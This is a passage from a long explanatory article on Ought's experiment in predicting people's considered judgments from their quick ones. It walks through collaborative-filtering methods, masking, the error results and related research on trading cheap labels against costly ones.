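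That result is relevant to Ought's longest time budgets because participants there also worked at their own pace. In the pilot, most of them stopped early, and a longer budget doesn't help people who think they have finished.

*Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model* (2026) also found a modest benefit from more time. People in the deliberate condition took 9.2 seconds per decision on average and got 91% right, while people in the intuitive condition took 5.6 seconds and got 87% right. The difference is half a standard deviation, which is not tiny, but the faster group had little room to improve.

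### Judging the news

Political statements differ from puzzles because people have loyalties as well as beliefs. One theory is that thinking longer makes people's judgments of these statements worse, because they use the extra time to find reasons for what their side would like to be true. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020), in *Fake news, fast and slow*, tested this with about 1,000 people from Mechanical Turk. Each person saw 16 real headlines from social media, half of them true and half false, and said whether each described something that had actually happened. About 600 people answered twice. For the first answer, they had seven seconds, roughly the time it takes to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time. They then saw the headline again and could think for as long as they wanted.

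Reflection reduced belief in the false headlines and left belief in the true ones almost unchanged. It helped equally whether or not a headline suited the reader's politics. Based on the statistical model's coefficients, the odds that someone would accept a false headline fell by about a third. For example, if 30% of people believed a headline at first, about 23% would still believe it after thinking. This is consistent with the rise in accuracy on Politifact, but it isn't evidence for or against the rise in squared error, because participants answered yes or no and gave no probabilities.

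The other 400 or so people judged each headline only once, without any time pressure. On headlines that went against their politics, they told true from false better than the first group did in its considered second answers. Bago and colleagues found the same in an earlier test with 623 people and politically neutral headlines, but not with headlines that suited the reader's politics. It seems that giving a quick answer first can make people's final answer worse, even when they are free to revise it. Ought always asked for a fast judgment first, so its slow judgments may be somewhat worse than if the same people had answered only once. The effect was too small to account for much of the 0.242 on Politifact, where the bigger problem was overconfidence.

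### When people can look things up

Thinking longer cannot supply a missing fact, as the question about the bushpig showed. *Deliberation in Guesstimation* (2025) describes an experiment similar to the Fermi task, in which people estimated quantities aloud, first by gut feeling and then after deliberation. The two sets of estimates differed significantly. Participants sometimes got stuck because they could not think of another way to break a question down. Unlike Ought's Fermi participants, however, they could do research, and a single fact was often enough to improve their answer. One person first guessed that Dhaka has 10,000 smartphone users, then raised the estimate after learning that millions of people live there.

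People could search online when judging Politifact statements, yet accuracy rose less there than on Fermi. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) offer a possible reason in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In five experiments, they asked people to judge popular news articles and compared the answers with the majority view of six professional fact-checkers. In the second experiment, 1,010 Americans each judged one false or misleading article within two days of its publication, then judged it again after being encouraged to search online. The share who believed the article rose by 7.1 percentage points, because 17.6% of those who had correctly rejected it changed their answer to "true", while 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their answer to "false or misleading".

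Searching raised belief in false articles in all five experiments, by 5.7 to 10.7 points. It often raised belief in true articles too, by 15 points in the last experiment but by only about two in the second, a rise too small to rule out chance. In the experiments where people answered twice, as Ought's participants did, searching raised belief in false articles more than in true ones.

In the last experiment, Aslett and colleagues recorded what Google showed people. Those whose results included a fair number of unreliable news sites became more likely to believe a false article, while those who saw only very reliable sites did not. People chose their own search terms, so this doesn't prove that the unreliable results caused the change. When people pasted in the headline or address of a false article, 77% of their searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.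 One article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable outlets are unlikely to use, and most of the searches that led to unreliable sites contained it.

The effect is probably weaker for Ought's political statements. Most of the articles were only a few days old when people searched for them, whereas someone checking Rob Portman's claim about jobs in Ohio could find official figures that had been public for years. The effect may not fade quickly, however. When Aslett and colleagues repeated the second experiment three to six months after the articles appeared, searching still raised belief in the false ones by 6.6 points. The workers in Ought's pilot also used a restricted search engine, and their accuracy rose by nine points with more time. In both sets of results, research made people surer without making them much better at telling true from false. Evans and colleagues do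 not report results for true and false statements separately, so it is unclear whether research also made Ought's participants more willing to believe the false ones.

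## How was prediction turned into a machine-learning problem?

The algorithms in the main study had to predict each person's slow judgment, whether or not the extra time had made it more accurate. Evans and colleagues write a judgment as *h*(*q*, *u*, *t*), a probability between 0 and 1. The question, including its wording and any accompanying details, is *q*, the participant is *u*, and the time is *t*, with 0 for the fast judgment, 1 for the medium one and 2 for the slow one. When Alice's slow judgment on the question about quarters and Canada is 95%, *h*(Canada, Alice, 2) = 0.95.

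An algorithm's prediction of that number is *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2). The team set aside a random set *T* of question-person pairs for testing and scored each algorithm by

mean squared error = (1/|*T*|) Σ [*h*(*q*, *u*, 2) − *ĥ*(*q*, *u*, 2)]²,

where |*T*| is the number of pairs and the sum runs over all of them. Only slow judgments count towards the score, but the algorithm can learn from all three kinds.

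Under this score, the best prediction is the average of the answers a person might give. If Alice is equally likely to end at 5% or 95%, an algorithm should predict 50%, just as it should if she is certain to stay at 50%. This is a weakness because the project wanted algorithms that "know what they know", and a single number doesn't show how far off it is likely to be. Evans and colleagues report only the squared error. To measure whether the algorithms knew how uncertain their predictions were, the team would have needed a range or a distribution from each one, and a count of how often the slow judgment fell inside it.

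### A table with most of its cells empty

In his 2017 talk, Evans drew the data as a large table. Each row is a statement and each column holds one person's answers at one time, so five people at three times take up fifteen columns. The last column holds the slow judgments the algorithm has to predict. Most cells are blank. The blanks become more common towards the right because Evans planned to collect the most judgments where they were cheapest.

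If the times are stacked behind one another instead of side by side, the table becomes a tensor, a block with three dimensions: question, person and time. Evans described the task as filling in a tensor's missing cells. In the main study, the Politifact tensor has about 3.2 million cells, and the judgments fill 0.25% of them, compared with 0.4% for Fermi.

Ought's prediction problem is collaborative filtering with a time dimension added. Collaborative filtering predicts a person's rating of an item from other people's ratings and ratings of other items. For example, a film service such as Netflix has a table of ratings by viewer and film, nearly all of it blank, and wants to predict the missing ratings. Ought scores only the predictions for the last time period.

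Evans and colleagues compare their problem to content-based collaborative filtering, in which the algorithm also gets a description of each item. In *The Deep Journey from Content to Collaborative Filtering*, Barkan, Koenigstein and Yogev (2016) trained a neural network to read the description of a film or an app and predict the list of numbers that a collaborative-filtering algorithm would use to represent it. Such a network can produce these numbers for a film that nobody has rated yet. The equivalent for Ought would be to work out from the wording alone that a question about the area of Canada is like one about the area of Brazil.

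The task also resembles semi-supervised learning, in which only a few training examples carry the label that the algorithm has to predict. Here that label is the slow judgment, but the other examples at least have a quick guess. Evans therefore also mentioned weak supervision, which means training on noisy or biased labels. Quick guesses vary a lot and cluster at 50%, so they are both noisy and biased. Ought suggested that an algorithm could treat a quick guess as a rough version of the slow judgment, or use the guesses as a regularizer, a constraint that keeps it from fitting the few slow judgments too closely.

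### A change of target

The pilot study used the ground truth in place of the five days of deliberation that Evans had imagined. The ground truth already existed, so the team only had to collect quicker judgments. To compare how much human work different datasets required, the team counted each ground-truth answer as seven minutes.

This substitute for Alice's judgment is easier to defend for Politifact, where a journalist researched each statement, than for Fermi, where a script computed the answers.

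At test time, the pilot's algorithms also had Alice's first quick guess, and possibly her later quick guesses and other people's. For comparison, the team also ran a logistic regression model that used no human judgments. It gave each feature of a question a weight and turned the weighted sum into a probability, with a penalty that pushed many of the weights to zero. The features included a numerical summary of the words' meanings and, for Fermi, counts of characters, plus signs and so on.

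For the main study, the team made each participant's own slow judgment the target. In the pilot, the target was the truth, so for the statement about quarters and Canada, which is true, it would have been 100% for every participant. An algorithm could pool everyone's guesses, and differences between people mattered only if some were more reliable than others. In the main study, if Bob ends at 90% and a third judge, Carol, at 20%, the algorithm should predict 90% for Bob and 20% for Carol. It therefore has to learn Carol's mistakes, along with any participant's habit of rounding up to certainty.

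Evans and colleagues note that they could have kept the fact-checkers' verdicts in the data as an expert's especially slow judgments, but they did not try this.

### Masking

In the main study, everyone who gave a fast judgment on a question also gave a slow one. The data therefore did not match the pattern Evans had drawn, with many fast judgments and few slow ones. The team imitated that pattern by masking, or hiding some of the judgments from the training data. Researchers in semi-supervised learning do much the same when they remove all but 5% of the labels from a complete dataset.

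The table shows which judgments remained at each of the three levels, and for what share of the question-person pairs. The last two columns give the average time per pair needed to collect such a dataset, calculated from the time budgets on the assumption that participants always used all their time.

| Level | Fast only | Fast and medium | All three | Time per Fermi pair | Time per Politifact pair |
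|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked | 0% | 0% | 100% | 255 seconds | 480 seconds |
| Light | 60% | 30% | 10% | 57 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Heavy | 90% | 7% | 3% | 26 seconds | 50 seconds |

Heavy masking thus simulates a dataset that takes about a tenth as much human time to collect. It left very little to learn from, because 3% of all the slow judgments is only about 190 for Fermi and 80 for Politifact, and some of those were used for testing.

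A researcher who actually collected mostly fast judgments would use the time saved to collect more of them, perhaps on thousands of further questions. Masking removes slow judgments without adding anything in their place, so it can show how much worse an algorithm does without them, but not whether collecting mostly fast judgments would give better predictions for the same total cost. The pilot came closer to testing this, because Evans fixed the total cost of the human work and varied how much of it went to quick answers.

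The team also removed some of the faster judgments on test cases from the training data. If Alice's slow judgment on Canada was in the test set, the team removed her medium judgment on Canada and, with 80% probability, her fast one. Evans and colleagues say they wanted a clear separation between training and test data. The medium judgment would often have revealed the answer, since many people don't revise it. The team gives no reason for removing 80% of the fast judgments rather than all or none.

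The report describes this step as coming before the "additional masking" for Light and Heavy. This suggests, though the report doesn't say so outright, that the step also applied to the unmasked runs. If so, "unmasked" means only that the training pairs kept all their slow judgments.

This step, described in a footnote, changes the problem a good deal. In about four out of five test cases, unlike in the pilot, the algorithm lacked the person's own quick guess about the question. To predict Alice's answer on Canada, it had to use other people's judgments about Canada and Alice's judgments about other things. If a political statement had only one judge and that judge's answer was in the test set, the training data usually contained no judgments of that statement.

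### A small example

The following invented answers show how the algorithms work. Each cell gives a person's fast, medium and slow judgment, in percent. The questions are those from the Fermi task about the blue whale's weight, the drive from London to Amsterdam, and the quarters and Canada.

| Question | Alice | Bob | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whale | 50, 30, 10 | 40, 20, 10 | 50, 60, 80 |
| Drive | 60, 70, 80 | 60, 80, 90 | 50, 50, 30 |
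| Canada | hidden | 50, 70, 90 | 50, 40, 20 |

The task is to predict Alice's slow judgment on Canada, which is 95%. Her fast and medium judgments are both hidden, as in most test cases. Bob tends to agree with her and Carol does not. This pattern is much clearer than any in the real data, so the predictions below show how each method works but not which one is best.

The methods differ in what they use besides other people's answers:

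| Method | Who gave each answer | The order of the three times | The wording of the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | Yes | No | No |
| Singular value decomposition | Yes | No | No |
| Neural collaborative filtering | Yes | Yes | Not stated |
| Linear neural collaborative filtering | Yes | Yes, as a straight line | Not stated |
| Hierarchical Bayesian linear regression | No | Yes, as a straight line | No |

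### Nearest neighbours

For the first two methods, the team used Surprise, a Python library for recommender systems. These methods work on a table of people and items, with no place for time, so the team treated each combination of a person and a time as a separate person. Alice, for example, becomes fast Alice, medium Alice and slow Alice, and the 619 Fermi participants become 1,857.

The nearest-neighbours method predicts slow Alice's answer by averaging other people's answers to the same question, with more weight for those who answered like her elsewhere. The basic formula in Surprise's *k-NN inspired algorithms* is

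prediction = Σ sim(*v*) *r*(*v*) / Σ sim(*v*),

where *r*(*v*) is the answer of neighbour *v*, and sim(*v*) is how similar that neighbour is to slow Alice. The sums run over the *k* most similar neighbours who answered the question, with *k* set to 40 by default. The library also has versions that adjust for each person's average answer, and it can compare questions instead of people. Evans and colleagues do not say which version they used.

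With the basic version's default settings, the library compares people by the mean squared difference between their ratings, as in *KNNBasic analysis*, a notebook that applies this version to film ratings. If that difference is *d*, the similarity is 1/(1 + *d*). For example, on the whale and the drive, slow Alice answered 10% and 80% and slow Bob answered 10% and 90%, so *d* is 0.005 and their similarity is 0.995. Slow Carol answered 80% and 30%, so her *d* with Alice is 0.37 and their similarity is 0.73.

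The fast, medium and slow versions of Bob and Carol are the six neighbours who answered the Canada question. Their weighted average is 55%, close to the plain average of 53%. The weights have little effect because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so even people who always give opposite answers have a similarity of 0.5. On film ratings from one to five stars, the same formula can give a similarity as low as 0.06. Unless the team rescaled the probabilities or chose another measure, its nearest-neighbours method was close to a plain average of the neighbours' answers. A smaller *k* would help in this example. With *k* = 2, the neighbours are slow Bob and medium Bob, and the prediction is 80%.

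If Alice's fast judgment on Canada had not been masked, the method would have treated fast Alice as a seventh neighbour, with a similarity of 0.91, lower than medium Bob's. The method has no information that fast Alice and slow Alice are the same person.

### Singular value decomposition

What Surprise calls SVD is the method that Simon Funk popularised during the Netflix Prize, a contest to improve film recommendations. With the symbols adapted to this problem, the formula in Surprise's *Matrix Factorization-based algorithms* is

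prediction = *μ* + *b*(*v*) + *c*(*q*) + *p*(*v*) · *w*(*q*).

Here *μ* is the average of the training judgments, *b*(*v*) is an adjustment for a person-time combination such as slow Alice, and *c*(*q*) is an adjustment for the question. The last term captures patterns of agreement. To calculate it, the algorithm multiplies two lists of numbers, *p*(*v*) and *w*(*q*), pair by pair and adds up the results. Each list has 100 numbers by default.

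The algorithm learns all these numbers from the judgments it has. It starts with small random values in the lists, predicts a known judgment, and shifts each number slightly to reduce the error. It then does the same for every other judgment and repeats the whole round, by default 20 times. A penalty on large values discourages it from fitting noise.

In the invented table, the averages and adjustments alone would put slow Alice at 47% on Canada if there were no penalty. Her two known answers are a little low on average, and the Canada question gets slightly higher answers than the other two. The last term raises this prediction. For simplicity, suppose that everyone's baseline is 50%, each list has only one number, and there is again no penalty. The best fit then gives the questions weights of −1 for the whale, 0.88 for the drive and 0.89 for Canada, and gives slow Alice a value of 37.5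 percentage points. This reproduces her known answers fairly well (12.5% instead of 10%, and 83% instead of 80%) and predicts 50 + 0.89 × 37.5, or about 83%, for Canada. The whale's weight has the opposite sign from the other two because people who give a low answer on the whale tend to give high ones on the other questions.

To learn a value for slow Alice, the method needs some of her slow judgments on other questions. If the training data has none, the library sets *b*(*v*) and *p*(*v*) to zero, which leaves only the overall average and the adjustment for the question. This probably happened often with masking. For a participant with four other questions in the training data, the chance that all four slow judgments were hidden is about 66% under Light and 89% under Heavy. The basic nearest-neighbours method does even worse here, because it finds no similar people and predicts the average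 of all the training judgments, whatever the question.

### Neural collaborative filtering

SVD combines a person's numbers and a question's numbers by a fixed rule, multiplication. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017) replaced this rule with a neural network. The algorithm learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each person and each item. The network passes both lists through several layers to produce a score. The older rule is a special case in which the network multiplies the lists pair by pair and adds the results.

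He and colleagues illustrate the limits of the older rule with an example in which it must place four users on a plane so that similar users are close together. The fourth user is most like the first (a similarity of 0.6), then the third (0.4), then the second (0.2). But given where the first three are, any spot close to the first user is closer to the second than to the third. Longer lists would solve this, but He and colleagues warn that they can make the algorithm fit noise, especially when the table is sparse, and Ought's was very sparse.

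Evans and colleagues adapted the method, which was developed for data that record only whether someone watched, bought or clicked on something, to judgments over time. Their network takes the embeddings for Alice and the Canada question and predicts her judgment at each time, such as 50%, 66% and 85%. It uses the same embedding for Alice throughout, so what it learns from her fast judgments can also inform its predictions of her slow ones. It can also learn that people tend to start near 50% and then move towards 0% or 100%.

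In the linear version, the judgments have to change by equal steps. This gives the network less to learn, since a starting point and a slope determine all three judgments. If the training data contain someone's fast and medium judgments on a question, say 50% and 65%, the straight line through them gives 80% for the slow judgment. However, a line fits less well when someone's judgments change mostly in the last step. Alice's judgments on Canada (50%, 65% and 95%) are not on a line, and the closest line runs through 47.5%, 70% and 92.5%. A line can also leave the range of possible answers. For example, one through 50% and 80% reaches 110%. Evans and colleagues do not describe how they dealt with that.

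It is also unclear whether the question embeddings used the wording of the questions. He and colleagues used only the identities of people and items, though they noted that descriptions could be added for new people or items. The Ought team tried several language models, but had trouble training them on so little data and published no scores for them. The formal problem includes the text of each question, but possibly none of the algorithms with published scores used it.

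### Hierarchical Bayesian linear regression

The last method drops the distinction between people. To predict what Alice will conclude about Canada, it pools all the judgments on that question, whoever made them, and fits a straight line through them over time. Evans and colleagues give no formula. A standard model of this kind, given here as an illustration, is

*h*(*q*, *u*, *t*) = *a*(*q*) + *b*(*q*) *t* + noise,

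where *a*(*q*) is the question's starting point and *b*(*q*) its slope. The participant *u* does not appear on the right-hand side, so everyone gets the same prediction.

On Canada, the average of Bob's and Carol's judgments rises from 50% to 55% and stays there. Bob's 90% and Carol's 20% largely cancel out, so the best straight line through their six judgments reaches 56% at the last time. The prediction is therefore 56% for Alice or anyone else.

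The model is called "hierarchical" because it assumes that different questions have similar starting points and slopes, and pulls each question's line towards the typical one. The fewer judgments a question has, the stronger the pull. In the invented table, the typical line ends at about 52%, so the prediction for Canada would fall between 52% and 56%. A question with no judgments gets the typical line.

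If Alice's own fast judgment isn't masked, it gets no more weight in the pool than Bob's or Carol's. In a simple version without the pull, it can even move the prediction in the wrong direction. For example, a first guess of 90% raises the start of the line and tilts it downwards, so the prediction for her slow judgment falls from 56% to 54%. But people who started out confident seldom changed their answer, so a first guess of 90% is good evidence of a high slow judgment.

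But the method has relatively little to learn, because its design already specifies that the relevant judgments are those on the same question. Linear neural collaborative filtering also assumes straight-line relationships, but according to Evans and colleagues, it could not learn which judgments to base them on.

### What the scores were compared with

Besides Clairvoyant and the model that always predicts 50%, the team scored a third simple predictor, Clairvoyant Mean. It also has access to the correct answer, but it allows for people's doubts and mistakes. If a statement is true, it predicts the probability that people typically give to true statements, and it does the same for false ones. For Alice on the Canada question, it predicts roughly 67%.

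Two members of the team, Ryan Carey and Tom McGrath, also attempted the task by hand to learn how close the algorithms came to human performance. They tried to predict the hidden slow judgments from the judgments in the training data. Ought reports that they found this very challenging.

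## How well did the models predict slow judgments?

The pilot study tested how best to spend a fixed amount of human time. For each task, Evans kept the total human time behind the training data constant and varied the mix of quick and slower judgments. The dataset he called "snap and answer" had 9.8 quick judgments for every slower one, and the one he called "same spend" had 2.3. The target was the ground truth, and each ground-truth label counted as seven minutes of work.

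At these rates, an hour of work on the Fermi task yields 720 five-second guesses, 11 judgments at the full 320 seconds, or eight or nine ground-truth labels. The time per label looks too short for Politifact, where workers could spend nine minutes on a single judgment and a fact-checker may need far longer.

Evans showed the results as curves, without giving numbers, and concluded that giving people time for research or calculation helps the models in both tasks. This is plausible because the models were predicting the truth, and people's slowest Fermi judgments were right far more often than their quickest. The result also counts somewhat against the hope that a dataset could consist almost entirely of quick guesses. But both datasets contained more quick judgments than slower ones, so the comparison can't show whether the quick ones were worth buying. According to a draft paper reproduced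 in the slides, they were useful for predicting more considered judgments.

### The main results

In the main study, the models predicted each participant's own slow judgments. Evans and colleagues reported these average squared errors at the three levels of masking (lower is better).

| Method | Fermi, unmasked | Fermi, light | Fermi, heavy | Politifact, unmasked | Politifact, light | Politifact, heavy |
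|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Singular value decomposition | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Linear neural collaborative filtering | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Hierarchical Bayesian linear regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
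| Clairvoyant (knows the truth) | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Clairvoyant Mean (knows the truth) | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |

With unmasked data, the hierarchical regression did best on both tasks. Compared with always guessing 50%, it reduced the error by 29% on Fermi and 10% on Politifact. Measured by the square root of the error, a typical Fermi prediction was off by 31 percentage points instead of 37, and a typical Politifact prediction by 35 instead of 37. Predictions that are off by 35 points are of little use to anyone who wants to know what Alice will conclude.

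Singular value decomposition came close behind nearest neighbours and was slightly ahead on Fermi under heavy masking. Nearest neighbours lost most of its advantage on Fermi as the team hid more judgments. Evans and colleagues had expected the neural methods to do well, because they learn about both people and questions and also use the order of the three judgments. But on Fermi they scored about the same as always predicting 50%, and the linear version did slightly worse than that under masking.

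Evans and colleagues don't report error bars or the size of the test set. If the test set was a fifth of the data, it contained about 530 slow judgments on Politifact, and the standard error of the 0.137 could be as large as 0.005. The difference between two algorithms is more certain, because both were tested on the same cases, but gaps of 0.001 or 0.002 are too small to be meaningful. Twice in the table, an algorithm scored slightly better after the team hid more of its training data, presumably by chance. The lead of the two best methods over the neural ones on Fermi is much too large to be chance.

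### Did fast judgments replace slow ones?

Although heavy masking left only 3% of the slow judgments, the lowest error rose just from 0.098 to 0.112 on Fermi and from 0.123 to 0.127 on Politifact, so the algorithms kept about two thirds of their advantage over always guessing 50% on Fermi and 70% of it on Politifact.

The losses from hiding slow judgments would be small if fast judgments were a good substitute, but also if the algorithms had learned little from the slow ones. The second explanation seems more likely for Politifact, because the whole advantage was only 0.014 and many statements had a single judge.

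The evidence that the fast judgments helped is stronger on Fermi. Heavy masking left too few slow judgments to learn much about any particular question. The hierarchical regression, which ignores who gave each answer, still scored 0.114 against 0.138. It probably got most of this advantage from other people's fast judgments of the same questions.

The team reported neither of two simple controls that would have settled this question. They could have trained the same algorithms on only the few remaining slow judgments, and any increase in error would have shown how much the fast ones contributed. Or they could have used the same amount of human time to collect complete sets of answers for a tenth as many pairs of people and questions.

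The table also lacks the most obvious baseline, which is to predict that people will keep their fast judgment. If Alice first answers 50% and ends at 95%, this baseline has a squared error of about 0.20, the same as always guessing 50%. If she starts at 90% and ends at 95%, its error is only 0.0025. Confident first answers tended not to change, so this baseline would probably have beaten the constant 50%, and it might have beaten every algorithm in the table. Evans and colleagues drew a straight line that predicts slow judgments from fast ones, but they gave no error for it.

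The comparison would not have been entirely fair to the algorithms, since in most test cases they did not have the person's own fast judgment. For the same reason, the main results mostly don't measure how well a person's fast judgment predicts their slow one, which is why the baseline matters. Anyone could still compute it from the answers that Ought published.

### How much would it help to know the truth?

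Clairvoyant uses the true answers but did far worse than always predicting 50%, because it doesn't account for how often people are wrong or unsure. Clairvoyant Mean, which does account for this, scored 0.111 on Fermi and 0.112 on Politifact.

Evans and colleagues took this as a sign that an algorithm would do better with a strong model of language and reasoning that could work out the true answers. The table supports this for Politifact, where no algorithm came near 0.112. Going from 0.123 to 0.112 would reduce the error by a further 9%. Current language models could probably judge most of these statements correctly, but by this measure that alone would still leave a typical error of 33 percentage points.

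On unmasked Fermi data, however, the hierarchical regression (0.098) and singular value decomposition (0.102) beat Clairvoyant Mean without knowing the correct answers. From other people's judgments, an algorithm can learn which questions people find easy and which mislead them, which it can't learn from the truth alone. If a statement is true but most people end up at 15%, Clairvoyant Mean still predicts about 67% and has a squared error of 0.27. An algorithm that has seen a few of those wrong answers will do much better. Giving such an algorithm the correct answers too might help further, but the two kinds of information overlap, and nobody tested the combination.

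The Clairvoyant Mean result also suggests that always predicting 50% was too easy a baseline on Politifact. Participants gave the correct answer an average probability of 64.5%. If that average had been the same for true and false statements, predicting it would have scored 0.116. Clairvoyant Mean did better, probably because participants judged one kind of statement better than the other. If half the statements were true, the figures imply averages of about 71% on one kind and 58% on the other. The average slow judgment would then have been about six points away from 50%, and always predicting that average would have scored 0.133. Against this baseline, the best algorithm's improvement on Politifact falls from 10% to under 8%.

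### Later experiments with cheap and costly labels

Other researchers have since run fuller versions of the pilot's budget experiment, usually with a machine as the cheap judge. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) priced a correct label at one imaginary dollar and a weak label at ten cents. The weak labels came from a small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B. Mallen and Belrose trained a larger model, Llama-3 8B, first on weak labels and then on correct ones, and tried different ways of dividing each budget between the two.

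The table shows the best result for each budget using the most effective method tested, averaged over three question sets that test common sense and reading comprehension. The last column is calculated from the share of labels and the two prices.

| Budget | Accuracy | Weak share of the labels | Weak share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| $65 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | about half |
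| $1,025 | 84% | 30% | about 4% |
| $4,097 | 88% | 0% | 0% |

So a mixture beat either kind of label alone, as Evans and colleagues had hoped in their own setting, but only for a fairly narrow range of budgets. It was better to buy only weak labels with very little money and only correct ones with plenty. Mallen and Belrose also found that larger models needed fewer correct labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a broad test of knowledge with ten examples, the minimum that OpenAI's training service accepted. These models had already learned most of what they needed and used the labels mainly to learn how to apply it, whereas the algorithms that Evans and colleagues tested started without that knowledge.

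In image labelling, people often provide the quick labels, which take far less time than precise ones. *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026) compares ways of marking the objects in street scenes. Outlining everything precisely takes 150 hours per 100 images, rough outlines take 11.6 hours, scribbles 3.6 and single points 1.2. The time needed to outline 100 images precisely is enough to scribble on more than 4,000. When labelling time was limited, scribbles gave better results than precise outlines, rough outlines or points. This was partly because a segmentation model turned each scribble into a full outline, often a better one than the rough outlines people drew by hand. No software in 2018 could similarly turn a quick guess about Romney's budgets into a researched opinion.

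### When cheap labels do harm

Xu, James and Ryu (2026), in *From Theory to Decision Rule*, found that adding machine labels can make a model worse. They trained small networks to read medical images, using labels from experts and up to 50,000 from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on figures and captions from biomedical papers. They scored the networks on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the images. For images of lymph-node tissue that might contain cancer, 50,000 machine labels raised the score from 0.579 to 0.846 with 10 expert labels. With 100 expert labels, the machine labels lowered it from 0.868 to 0.851, and with 5,000 they lowered it from 0.970 to 0.874. Machine labels began to lower the score at 20 to 50 expert labels for photographs of skin lesions and at 250 to 500 for chest X-rays.

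The harm was probably greater than it had to be, because every label counted equally in training. When there were ten machine labels for each expert one, the expert labels had little effect on the result. Training on the machine labels first and the expert labels afterwards should do less damage. This fits with *Good Enough?* (2025), a study of medical image segmentation, which found that label quality matters a great deal for a model that is used directly but much less for one that gets further training on good labels.

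The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. BiomedCLIP got 27% of the tissue images wrong. When Xu and colleagues instead flipped 27% of the correct labels at random, the networks scored about 0.95 rather than 0.85. Random mistakes cancel out over thousands of images, while BiomedCLIP made the same mistake on similar images and the networks learned it. (On the chest X-rays the machine labels did better than random flips, because most of the diseases are rare and random flips produced a flood of false positives.)

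People also share some mistakes in their quick guesses, such as a common but wrong impression of how big Canada is. Unlike in cancer diagnosis, a shared mistake is a problem here only if people correct it when they think longer, because the algorithm should predict any mistakes that remain.

Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a cheap judge's accuracy does not determine its value. They prove, for a broad class of linear learners scored by squared error, that a judge's mistakes do harm only if the learner can reproduce them. In one of their examples, two sets of cheap judges have the same average squared error of 5, but a learner trained on one set has an error of 3 and a learner trained on the other has an error of 6. Suppose that some people guess too high when they are tired and others when a question is long. An algorithm with no information about tiredness can't learn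 the first habit, but it can learn the second if it has the length of each question. A researcher can't tell which case applies from unlabelled examples alone, however many there are, and so needs at least a few good labels.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, used a few good labels for this purpose. They trained reward models, which score a chatbot's answers, on three datasets. In each, they kept 5% of the labels clean and deliberately flipped some of the others, at rates that varied from example to example. Their method uses the clean labels to estimate how likely each of the others is to be wrong, then corrects for this in training. Compared with training on the noisy labels without the correction, it reduced the mean squared error from 0.107 to 0.059 on one dataset, from 0.122 to 0.102 on another and from 0.086 to 0.049 on the third. In a further test, extra clean labels stopped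 helping at about 60% of the clean set, or 3% of the data.

That is the same share of slow judgments that heavy masking left, so the method might be worth trying on the data from ThinkAgain. But like the masking experiment, the main comparison in *CleanRM* includes no model trained on the clean labels alone, so it doesn't show how much the noisy ones added. The noisy labels were also made by artificial flips, which are simpler than the mistakes people make in a hurry.

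### What would the predictions have been worth?

A cheap judgment can also save money without training anything. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, consider someone who wants to know the average of an expensive rating over many items. They collect a cheap rating for every item and an expensive one for a random share *p* of them, and use the second group to correct the average of the first. The best share is

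*p* = √[*c* · *M* / (*V* − *M*)],

where *c* is the cost of a cheap rating divided by that of an expensive one, *M* is the mean squared difference between the two ratings, and *V* is the variance of the expensive ones. As *M* approaches *V*, the cheap ratings become useless and the formula no longer applies. One should then buy an expensive rating every time.

If the cheap judge is much less reliable on some items than on others, it helps to get expensive ratings more often for the less reliable ones. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated how often one chatbot's answers beat another's, with a small language model as the cheap judge and repeated ratings by a larger one as the expensive judge. They requested expensive ratings more often where the small model's ratings were uncertain, and needed only about 40% of the usual budget for the same precision. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and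 colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual labels. It sends each item to a fast language model, a slower reasoning model or a human expert, depending on how uncertain the answer is. This reduced labelling costs by 79% while keeping the error under control.

The formula gives a rough idea of what the predictions in the main study would have been worth. Suppose someone wants to know the average slow judgment over a large set of questions. Each prediction costs one fast judgment, which is a seventeenth of the time for a slow one on Fermi and a sixteenth on Politifact. The error of always guessing 50% can stand in for *V*, which it slightly overstates. With the best *p*, the cost of reaching a given precision, as a share of the cost with slow judgments alone, is

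(√*M* + √[*c*(*V* − *M*)])² / *V*.

For the best unmasked error on Fermi, this comes to 95%, a saving of 5%. Under heavy masking it is 101%, and on Politifact it is 106% even with unmasked data, so in both cases it would be cheaper to ignore the predictions and collect only slow judgments. At these prices, an algorithm has to remove more than a fifth of the variance to save anything, and only the two best methods on Fermi did so. The result could be quite different for an algorithm that always has the person's own fast judgment. If that brought the error on Fermi down to half the variance, for example, the same precision would cost about 77% as much as with slow judgments alone.

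## Why could the models not do better?

Evans and colleagues mostly blamed their data rather than their algorithms. Besides the small difference between fast and slow judgments, they also thought that participants were too hard to tell apart, that each answer revealed too little, and that there were too few questions for an algorithm to learn from the wording. They suggested how a new dataset could avoid each problem.

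### Were some people better than others?

Collaborative filtering relies on people differing in consistent ways, so that if Bob's answers are a good guide to Alice's on one set of questions, they are also a good guide on the next. Participants' scores on Fermi varied widely, but a good score can be due to luck, and most people answered too few questions for luck to even out.

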